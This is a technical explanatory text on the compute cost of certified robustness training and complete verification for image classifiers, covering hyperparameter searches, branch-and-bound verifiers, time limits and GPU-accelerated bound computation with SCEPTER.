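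|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 160 | 80 | 120, 140 | 4.4 hours | 0.6 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 260 | 80 | 180, 220 | 4.4 hours | 0.6 hours |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 160 | 80 | 120, 140 | 14.6 hours | 9.6 hours |
| ImageNet at 64×64, ε = 1/255 | 80 | 20 | 60, 70 | 86 hours | 30 hours |

The two CIFAR-10 runs take the same time even though the run at ε = 2/255 has 100 fewer epochs. Its attack has eight steps instead of one, which raises the time per epoch from 62 to 98 seconds. On ImageNet, each epoch takes more than an hour because the dataset has 1.28 million images.

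Using a teacher increases total training time by about 17% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% on ImageNet and 70% on TinyImageNet, where the teacher trains for 100 epochs instead of 30. The extra time on TinyImageNet raised ordinary accuracy from 41.28% to 43.78% and certified accuracy from 26.53% to 27.88%.

### Searching for good settings

Certified training has many settings that affect each other. Kaulen and colleagues tuned 12 for interval training, 13 for CROWN-IBP, and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. These settings include the lengths of the warm-up and ramp-up, the learning rate and when it drops, the weight of the penalties from Shi and colleagues, and the ratio of training ε to test ε. Trying every combination of only two values for each of 14 settings would take 16,384 runs.

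Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead. The program trains ten networks with random settings and fits a statistical model that predicts ordinary and certified accuracy from the settings. It then picks the settings with the largest expected improvement, trains a network with them, updates the model and repeats. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 trials each, with different random seeds. The total of 300 training runs is similar to the budget for CTBENCH, which tried up to 250 combinations from a fixed grid.

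Each trial trains a network and estimates its certified accuracy with interval bounds, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN, running the slower methods only on images that the faster ones couldn't settle. The hours below cover these trials but not complete verification, which Kaulen and colleagues ran only on a selection of the best networks. Each search ran on one H100.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
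|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 51 | 96 | 159 | 758 |
| CROWN-IBP | 140 | 318 | 457 | 1,568 |
| SABR | 104 | 227 | 297 | 1,495 |
| MTL-IBP | 117 | 237 | 340 | 1,577 |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the figures as the total computation needed to find a Pareto front. Each front combines three searches, so the hours presumably cover all 300 trials. If so, a trial took 19 minutes on average with intervals on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and more than five hours with MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet. The hours in the table total about 7,900, or eleven months on one H100, and TinyImageNet accounts for two thirds of them.

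The quick estimate of certified accuracy reduces these hours, but it can lead to the wrong networks being selected. Kaulen and colleagues compared how the quick and complete methods ranked the same networks. The rankings were identical (a correlation of 1) for intervals on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but the correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. In that second case, the search may have discarded some networks that complete verification would have ranked higher.

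### What fewer trials would lose

To measure progress during a search, Kaulen and colleagues plot each network as a point, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and certified accuracy on the other, and draw a rectangle from the origin to each point. The *hypervolume* is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. A single network with accuracies of 80% and 50% would have a hypervolume of 0.40. The table shows the hypervolume after 10 and 50 trials per search, as a percentage of the hypervolume after 100 trials.

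| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 90; 99 | 86; 99 | 75; 99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 87; 96 | 69; 95 | 81; 97 |
| SABR | 90; 99 | 71; 97 | 76; 92 |
| MTL-IBP | 93; 99 | 75; 98 | 91; 99 |

The first ten trials use random settings, so the first figure in each cell shows how far random search gets with 30 networks. Stopping each search after 50 trials would save about half the GPU time. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, this would save nearly 800 hours and lose only 1% of the hypervolume. For SABR on the same dataset, it would lose 8%, which is more than many new methods gain. Kaulen and colleagues therefore advise users with limited compute to shorten the time limit for verification before cutting the number of trials.

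Someone who already has good settings can search far less. Kaulen and colleagues took De Palma and colleagues' published settings for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and varied only α, the weight of the interval loss, over 20 values. The full search gave similar results at ε = 8/255 and somewhat better ones at 2/255. Twenty runs are almost enough for a well-studied method and dataset, although that count excludes the earlier tuning.

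Unequal tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. Mao and colleagues argue that earlier papers tuned their settings too little. With systematic tuning and a corrected implementation, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 rose from 52.85% to 55.99% for interval bound propagation (IBP) and from 63.24% to 64.41% for MTL-IBP, reducing MTL-IBP's lead by about a fifth.

### Tuning on the test set

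Most papers in this field choose their settings by accuracy on the same images they use for the final results. This saves training images but inflates the results, because the best of several hundred networks probably scored well partly by luck on those images. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy near 60%, chance alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point.

Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice for their main results and then measured its effect. They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set of 20% of the training images and tested the chosen networks on the test set. The networks tuned on the test set always had better trade-offs at ε = 2/255 and almost always did at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the new networks trained without the 10,000 validation images, the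 smaller training set could explain part of the difference.

Random variation between training runs causes a similar problem. The search trains each configuration only once, so a lucky run can reach the front while a better configuration misses it. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. Training every configuration three times would give more reliable results but would lengthen the MTL-IBP search on TinyImageNet to about 4,700 hours.

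### A full bill

The total time for a hyperparameter search is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps per trial and the number of trials. For CIFAR-10, the timings of Shi and colleagues average 0.152 seconds per step over the whole run. A run of 62,560 steps therefore takes 2.6 hours, and 300 runs would take 793 hours, or 33 days, on one RTX 2080 Ti.

The table compares this projection with three of the searches by Kaulen and colleagues. Their step times are calculated from the total hours and include the quick verification of each network. Their batches have 512 images instead of 128, so a run has about a quarter as many steps.

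| Search | GPU | Seconds per step | Steps per run | Runs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, CIFAR-10 | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.152 | 62,560 | 300 | 793 |
| Intervals, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | H100 | 0.073 | 15,680 | 300 | 96 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | H100 | 0.181 | 15,680 | 300 | 237 |
| MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet | H100 | 0.603 | 31,360 | 300 | 1,577 |

Reducing any one factor reduces the total search time proportionally. The attack in MTL-IBP adds about half an hour to a single CIFAR-10 run and 141 hours to the whole search. The shorter schedule saves even more time. With the 3,200 epochs used in early work, 300 runs of plain interval training on CIFAR-10 would take about 14,600 hours, or 20 months, on an RTX 2080 Ti.

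## The cost of verifying a trained network

The verifier checks the test images one by one. For a network trained on interval bounds alone, it takes milliseconds to find most of the proofs that exist. A network trained with both interval bounds and attacks usually needs a search, which may run for 1,000 seconds on a single image. Verifying one such network can take more than a hundred times as long as training it.

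### The cascade

Verification programs try fast methods first and use slow ones only on the images that remain:

1. The program classifies the unaltered image. If the network gets it wrong, the image counts as a failure and needs no more work.
2. It bounds the margins with intervals. If every lower bound is positive, the network is robust on this image.
3. Otherwise it computes tighter bounds with CROWN-IBP or full CROWN.
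4. It hands the remaining images to a complete verifier, usually with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

If an attack finds a misclassified point in the box, the last step of verification is unnecessary because robustness cannot be proved. An image counts as not robust if the verifier reaches its time limit, so certified accuracy depends partly on how long the verifier may run.

Full CROWN is impractical for training CNN7, but in verification it can prove many images robust without the final step of complete verification. Kaulen and colleagues retrained an MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 using De Palma and colleagues' settings, and CROWN proved 50.09% of the test images robust. De Palma and colleagues had reached 63.24% with complete verification.

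### Branch and bound

Nearly all complete verifiers for ReLU networks use branch and bound. To prove that a margin stays positive, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished.
2. If not, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two. In one subproblem the neuron's input is at least 0, and in the other it is at most 0. The neuron's ReLU is linear in both, so it no longer needs two enclosing lines.
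3. It bounds the margin in each subproblem and drops those with a positive bound.
4. It splits the others on further neurons until no subproblem is left, a counterexample turns up or the time runs out.

The small worked network can be verified with only one split. Suppose we add a bias of 41 to its output, which is the only margin. The lowest true value is then 8, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −15 and the backward pass gives −1, so neither proves robustness. The program then splits on the second neuron of the first hidden layer, whose range is [−10, 18]. The lower bound rises to 4.25 where this neuron's input is at most 0, and to 0.31 where it is at least 0. Both are positive, so three bound computations complete the proof.

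The new bounds depend on using the sign of the neuron's input as a constraint. Without it, the bound in the first subproblem would still be −1. With $h_2$ for the neuron's input, the backward pass bounds the margin from below by a linear function f(x). Since $h_2$ is at most 0 in this subproblem,

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; f(x) \;\ge\; f(x) + \beta h_2 \qquad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0$$

The program evaluates the right-hand side over the original box, which is as easy as before, and looks for the β that gives the highest bound. In this example, the bound is −1 + 6β until β reaches 0.875, where the bound is highest.

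Splitting on all u unstable neurons would produce 2ᵘ subproblems. Even a CNN7 trained on intervals has more than 2,000 unstable neurons for a typical CIFAR-10 image at ε = 2/255, so 2ᵘ has over 600 digits. Branch and bound is practical only because most subproblems get a positive bound after a few splits. When they don't, extra time helps little, because ten times as much computation adds only about three levels of splits if every branch has to reach the same depth.

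### MN-BaB and αβ-CROWN

The certified accuracies in the previous sections come mainly from two verifiers, αβ-CROWN and MN-BaB. αβ-CROWN uses gradient steps to adjust the slopes of the ReLUs' linear lower bounds (α) and the multipliers for the splits (β). MN-BaB adds multi-neuron constraints, which make each bound tighter but slower to compute. Both verifiers bound many subproblems at once on a GPU.

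The choice of verifier seems to have little effect on certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the branch-and-bound verifier of De Palma and colleagues, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their results differed on 15 images at ε = 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. Running both verifiers would have raised certified accuracy very slightly and taken far longer, so Mao and colleagues used only MN-BaB.

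### How the training loss determines the verification time

The table shows the results of each stage of the cascade on the CTBENCH networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The three accuracy columns are cumulative, so the last is the certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in two ways. The lower figure is the share that switched between active and inactive among 50 random points in the box, and the higher figure is the share that is unstable according to interval bounds.

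| Training | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Unstable neurons | Training time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 0.97–1.26% | 12,000 | 130,000 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 1.16–1.69% | 27,000 | 190,000 |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 1.37–2.82% | 24,000 | 160,000 |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 1.00–1.68% | 110,000 | 110,000 |
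| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 1.32–2.64% | 45,000 | 300,000 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 1.53–3.42% | 36,000 | 270,000 |

The two fast methods find 97% of all the proofs for the network trained on intervals, but 36% for the MTL-IBP network, where intervals alone prove almost nothing. The MTL-IBP network has at most 2.7 times as many unstable neurons, but that is enough to leave 5,551 correctly classified images for the last step, compared with 1,292 for the network trained on intervals.

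By the same figures, complete verification with MN-BaB adds only 142 proofs for the network trained on intervals, at about 900 seconds of verification time per added proof. For the MTL-IBP network, it adds 4,110, at 66 seconds each. Skipping complete verification for the network trained on intervals would save nearly all of the 130,000 seconds and lower certified accuracy by 1.4 points. Skipping it for the MTL-IBP network would lower certified accuracy by 41 points.

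Networks trained only on PGD attacks are at the far end of this range. Mao and colleagues found no proofs for such networks on the first ten images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, their attacks failed on 7,241 test images. Running the verifier for the full 1,000 seconds on each of these would take 84 days.

For MTL-IBP, verification took 7.5 times as long as training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 2.5 times as long at ε = 8/255, and 8 times as long on MNIST at ε = 0.3. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, verification and training took equally long. On TinyImageNet, training took 150,000 seconds and verification took 5,100 seconds.

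The TinyImageNet figure is probably low because the verifier stopped early on hard images, possibly after running out of memory. The network's certified accuracy is 0.76 points below its accuracy under attack, so 76 images ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample. At 1,000 seconds each, these alone would have taken 76,000 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues used a different verifier, which took an average of 37 seconds per image on their MTL-IBP networks for TinyImageNet, or about 374,000 seconds per network.

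### Verification times on an H100

Kaulen and colleagues verified the best networks from their hyperparameter searches with αβ-CROWN in its standard configuration. The table shows the average seconds per test image and the total hours for all 10,000 images. The time limit per image was 300 seconds on MNIST and 1,000 seconds on the other datasets.

| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
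|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.2 s; 9 h | 7.4 s; 21 h | 13.7 s; 38 h | 16.3 s; 45 h |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 s; 75 h | 27.1 s; 75 h | 9.1 s; 25 h | 15.1 s; 42 h |
| SABR | 4.8 s; 13 h | 52.0 s; 145 h | 15.5 s; 43 h | 45.7 s; 127 h |
| MTL-IBP | 55.0 s; 153 h | 47.4 s; 131 h | 11.7 s; 33 h | 37.4 s; 104 h |

An average MTL-IBP training run for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 took 47 minutes on the same type of card, so verifying the network took more than 160 times as long as training it. At 8/255, verification took a quarter as long as at 2/255 and hardly depended on the loss. Kaulen and colleagues explain that complete verification improves on the faster methods most for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that the faster methods often find most of the proofs in other settings. The high MNIST average for MTL-IBP comes from only two networks.

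Altogether, complete verification of 128 CNN7 networks took about 7,900 GPU hours. The 16 searches that produced them had taken about as long.

Memory also limits the search. Kaulen and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN with the largest batch of subproblems that fitted on the GPU, which was 1,024 for CNN7 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but 16 for the larger TinyImageNet network. If a batch takes equally long in both cases, the verifier examines 1/64 as many subproblems on TinyImageNet before the time limit, a difference of six levels of splits. Verification on the 64×64 version of ImageNet took De Palma and colleagues roughly 12 days.

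### Width and depth

Kaulen and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 search at ε = 2/255 with smaller and larger networks. The narrow CNN7 has half as many filters per convolution as the standard one, and the wide version has twice as many. CNN5 is a shallower variant and CNN9 a deeper one. The table shows average seconds per image.

| Network | Time limit | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
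|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 300 s | 2.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 300 s | 2.5 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| Wide CNN7 | 300 s | 4.7 | 8.8 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| CNN9 | 300 s | 4.0 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Standard CNN7 | 1,000 s | 7.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 47.4 |

The standard CNN7 seems to take longest only because its time limit was longer. Among the other four networks, the training loss affects verification time more than size does. The wide CNN7 has four times as many filters per layer as the narrow one, but verifying it takes 1.9 times as long with interval training and slightly less time with MTL-IBP. Switching from intervals to SABR multiplies the time by four to six on each of these four networks. But the time limit hides part of the effect of size, because an image that would need 400 seconds on one network and 4,000 on another counts as 300 on both. Kaulen and colleagues warn that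 the shorter limit may also favour smaller networks in accuracy comparisons.

### What the time limit buys

Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the total verification time at ε = 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and from 1,585 to 227 hours for the SABR networks. These are 6.3-fold and 7-fold reductions, although Kaulen and colleagues, who report the figures, describe the saving as more than tenfold. For CIFAR-10, most of the networks on the Pareto fronts could still be identified with the shorter limit. TinyImageNet required a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the verification time.

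A few images also take up most of the verification time for MTL-IBP. The average per image was 7.5 seconds with the short limit and 47.2 with the long one. The difference comes entirely from images that were still unsettled after 100 seconds. The two averages imply that these images made up between 4.4% and 7.5% of the test set and took at least 84% of the verification time under the longer limit.

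A long time limit is still useful for final results because it produces more proofs and so a higher certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues recommend it for the results reported in a paper, where competing methods often differ by less than a percentage point. A comparison is fair only if every method gets the same limit, so a group comparing its results with published ones has to match the 1,000-second limit.

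They also argue that this practice has gone too far, because fair evaluation now takes so much computation that only groups with large computing facilities may be able to do this research. They want certified training to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of adding a few more proofs through ever longer time limits. They point out that short limits are enough to tell the methods apart.

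Quick proofs are also preferable in practice, because a system that relies on proofs has to find one for each new image as it arrives. Certified accuracy on a test set predicts how often a proof will exist for new images. If the system can't wait for branch and bound, the share of test images that CROWN-IBP's bounds prove robust is a more realistic guide. By that measure, the CTBENCH ranking for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 almost reverses. The bounds prove about 55% of images robust for networks trained with CROWN-IBP or intervals, 45% for SABR and 23% for MTL-IBP. Full CROWN would narrow the gap, since it proved half of the images robust for the retrained MTL-IBP network.

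### Faster bounds on GPUs

Branch and bound repeatedly computes the same kind of bound for one network, so faster bound software lets it examine more subproblems in the same time. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents SCEPTER, which removes repeated work from these computations. In a convolutional network, the positions of the zeros and repeated filter weights in the coefficient matrices depend on the architecture, not on the weights or the input. General libraries still work out these patterns on the CPU during every analysis, while the GPU is idle. SCEPTER works them out once and generates a GPU program for that architecture. In exact arithmetic, this program produces the same bounds as the general computation.

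The table compares SCEPTER with auto_LiRPA, the library of Xu and colleagues, and GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. Times are in milliseconds per image on an 80 GB A100. The first five networks had certified training. The batch size was 100 for the first network, 10 for the second and 1 for the rest, and ε also differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Network | Neurons | CROWN-IBP, SCEPTER | CROWN-IBP, auto_LiRPA | DeepPoly, SCEPTER | DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA | DeepPoly, GPUPoly |
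|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 4,852 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| Large convolutional | 62,464 | 0.79 | 13 | 16 | 56 | 90 |
| ResNetTiny | 311,796 | 121 | 586 | 593 | 1,475 | 3,804 |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 86 | 246 | 8,017 | 14,754 | 97,168 |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 132 | 567 | 45,465 | not completed | 492,269 |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 156 | 434 | 189,889 | not completed | not completed |
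| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2,396 | 3,014 | 908,540 | not completed | not completed |

On the 41 test networks that both SCEPTER and auto_LiRPA completed with DeepPoly, SCEPTER was on average 5.7 times as fast. It was on average 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly, also on 41 shared networks. But 28 of the 41 networks in each comparison have fewer than 10,000 neurons. On networks with 100,000 to a million neurons, the range that includes CNN7, SCEPTER was twice as fast as auto_LiRPA with DeepPoly and 4.7 times as fast with CROWN-IBP. On larger networks the GPU spends more of its time on arithmetic, so removing the CPU's work probably saves a smaller share of the total time.

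SCEPTER reduces memory use less than it reduces running time. For DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA's peak memory was 1.4 times SCEPTER's, and for interval bounds the two were about equal. Singh and colleagues left GPUPoly out of this comparison because it processes images one at a time.

Training could in principle also benefit, since the generated program still works after the weights change. But the evaluation only covers computing bounds for trained networks, not computing gradients or running training.

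Faster bound computation helps verification much more on some problems than on others. Singh and colleagues tested SCEPTER with input splitting, a form of branch and bound that divides the input box instead of splitting on neurons. It suits problems with few inputs, such as controllers, better than images with thousands of values. On 80 stability properties of a drone controller, SCEPTER examined subregions about five times as fast as auto_LiRPA. It proved all 80 within 19 seconds each, while auto_LiRPA proved 12 within its 25-second limit. On 36 safety checks for other control systems, SCEPTER was 3.4 times as fast but settled 33, compared with 32 for auto_LiRPA. Faster bounds also don't reduce the time spent on images that still reach a fixed time limit.

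### How large a network can be

VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from the benchmarks of the annual neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, has 59 times as many neurons as CNN7. DeepPoly took 15 minutes on a single VGG-16 image even with SCEPTER, and a little over three minutes on ResNet50. Singh and colleagues also tried αβ-CROWN, which ran out of GPU memory on ResNet50 and timed out on VGG-16.

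The proofs for these two networks cover only input changes smaller than almost any that matter in practice. The radius was 0.000075 for VGG-16 and 0.00004 for ResNet50, both less than 1% of 2/255, the smaller of the usual radii for CIFAR-10. The results therefore show that the bound computation fits on a GPU, but not that networks of this size can be proved robust at the radii used in certified training.

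Certified training can save more verification time than specialised software if the verifier makes use of stable neurons. BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, first computes interval bounds, then runs backward passes only for neurons that are still unstable under those bounds. On the ResNet18 with certified training, SCEPTER took 8.0 seconds per image with DeepPoly and 0.15 seconds with BoxPoly. auto_LiRPA's version of BoxPoly took 0.42 seconds, which is also far faster than SCEPTER's DeepPoly. On a ResNet18 trained on PGD attacks, SCEPTER's BoxPoly took 5.0 seconds, 34 times as long as on the certified network, even though ε was 25 times smaller.
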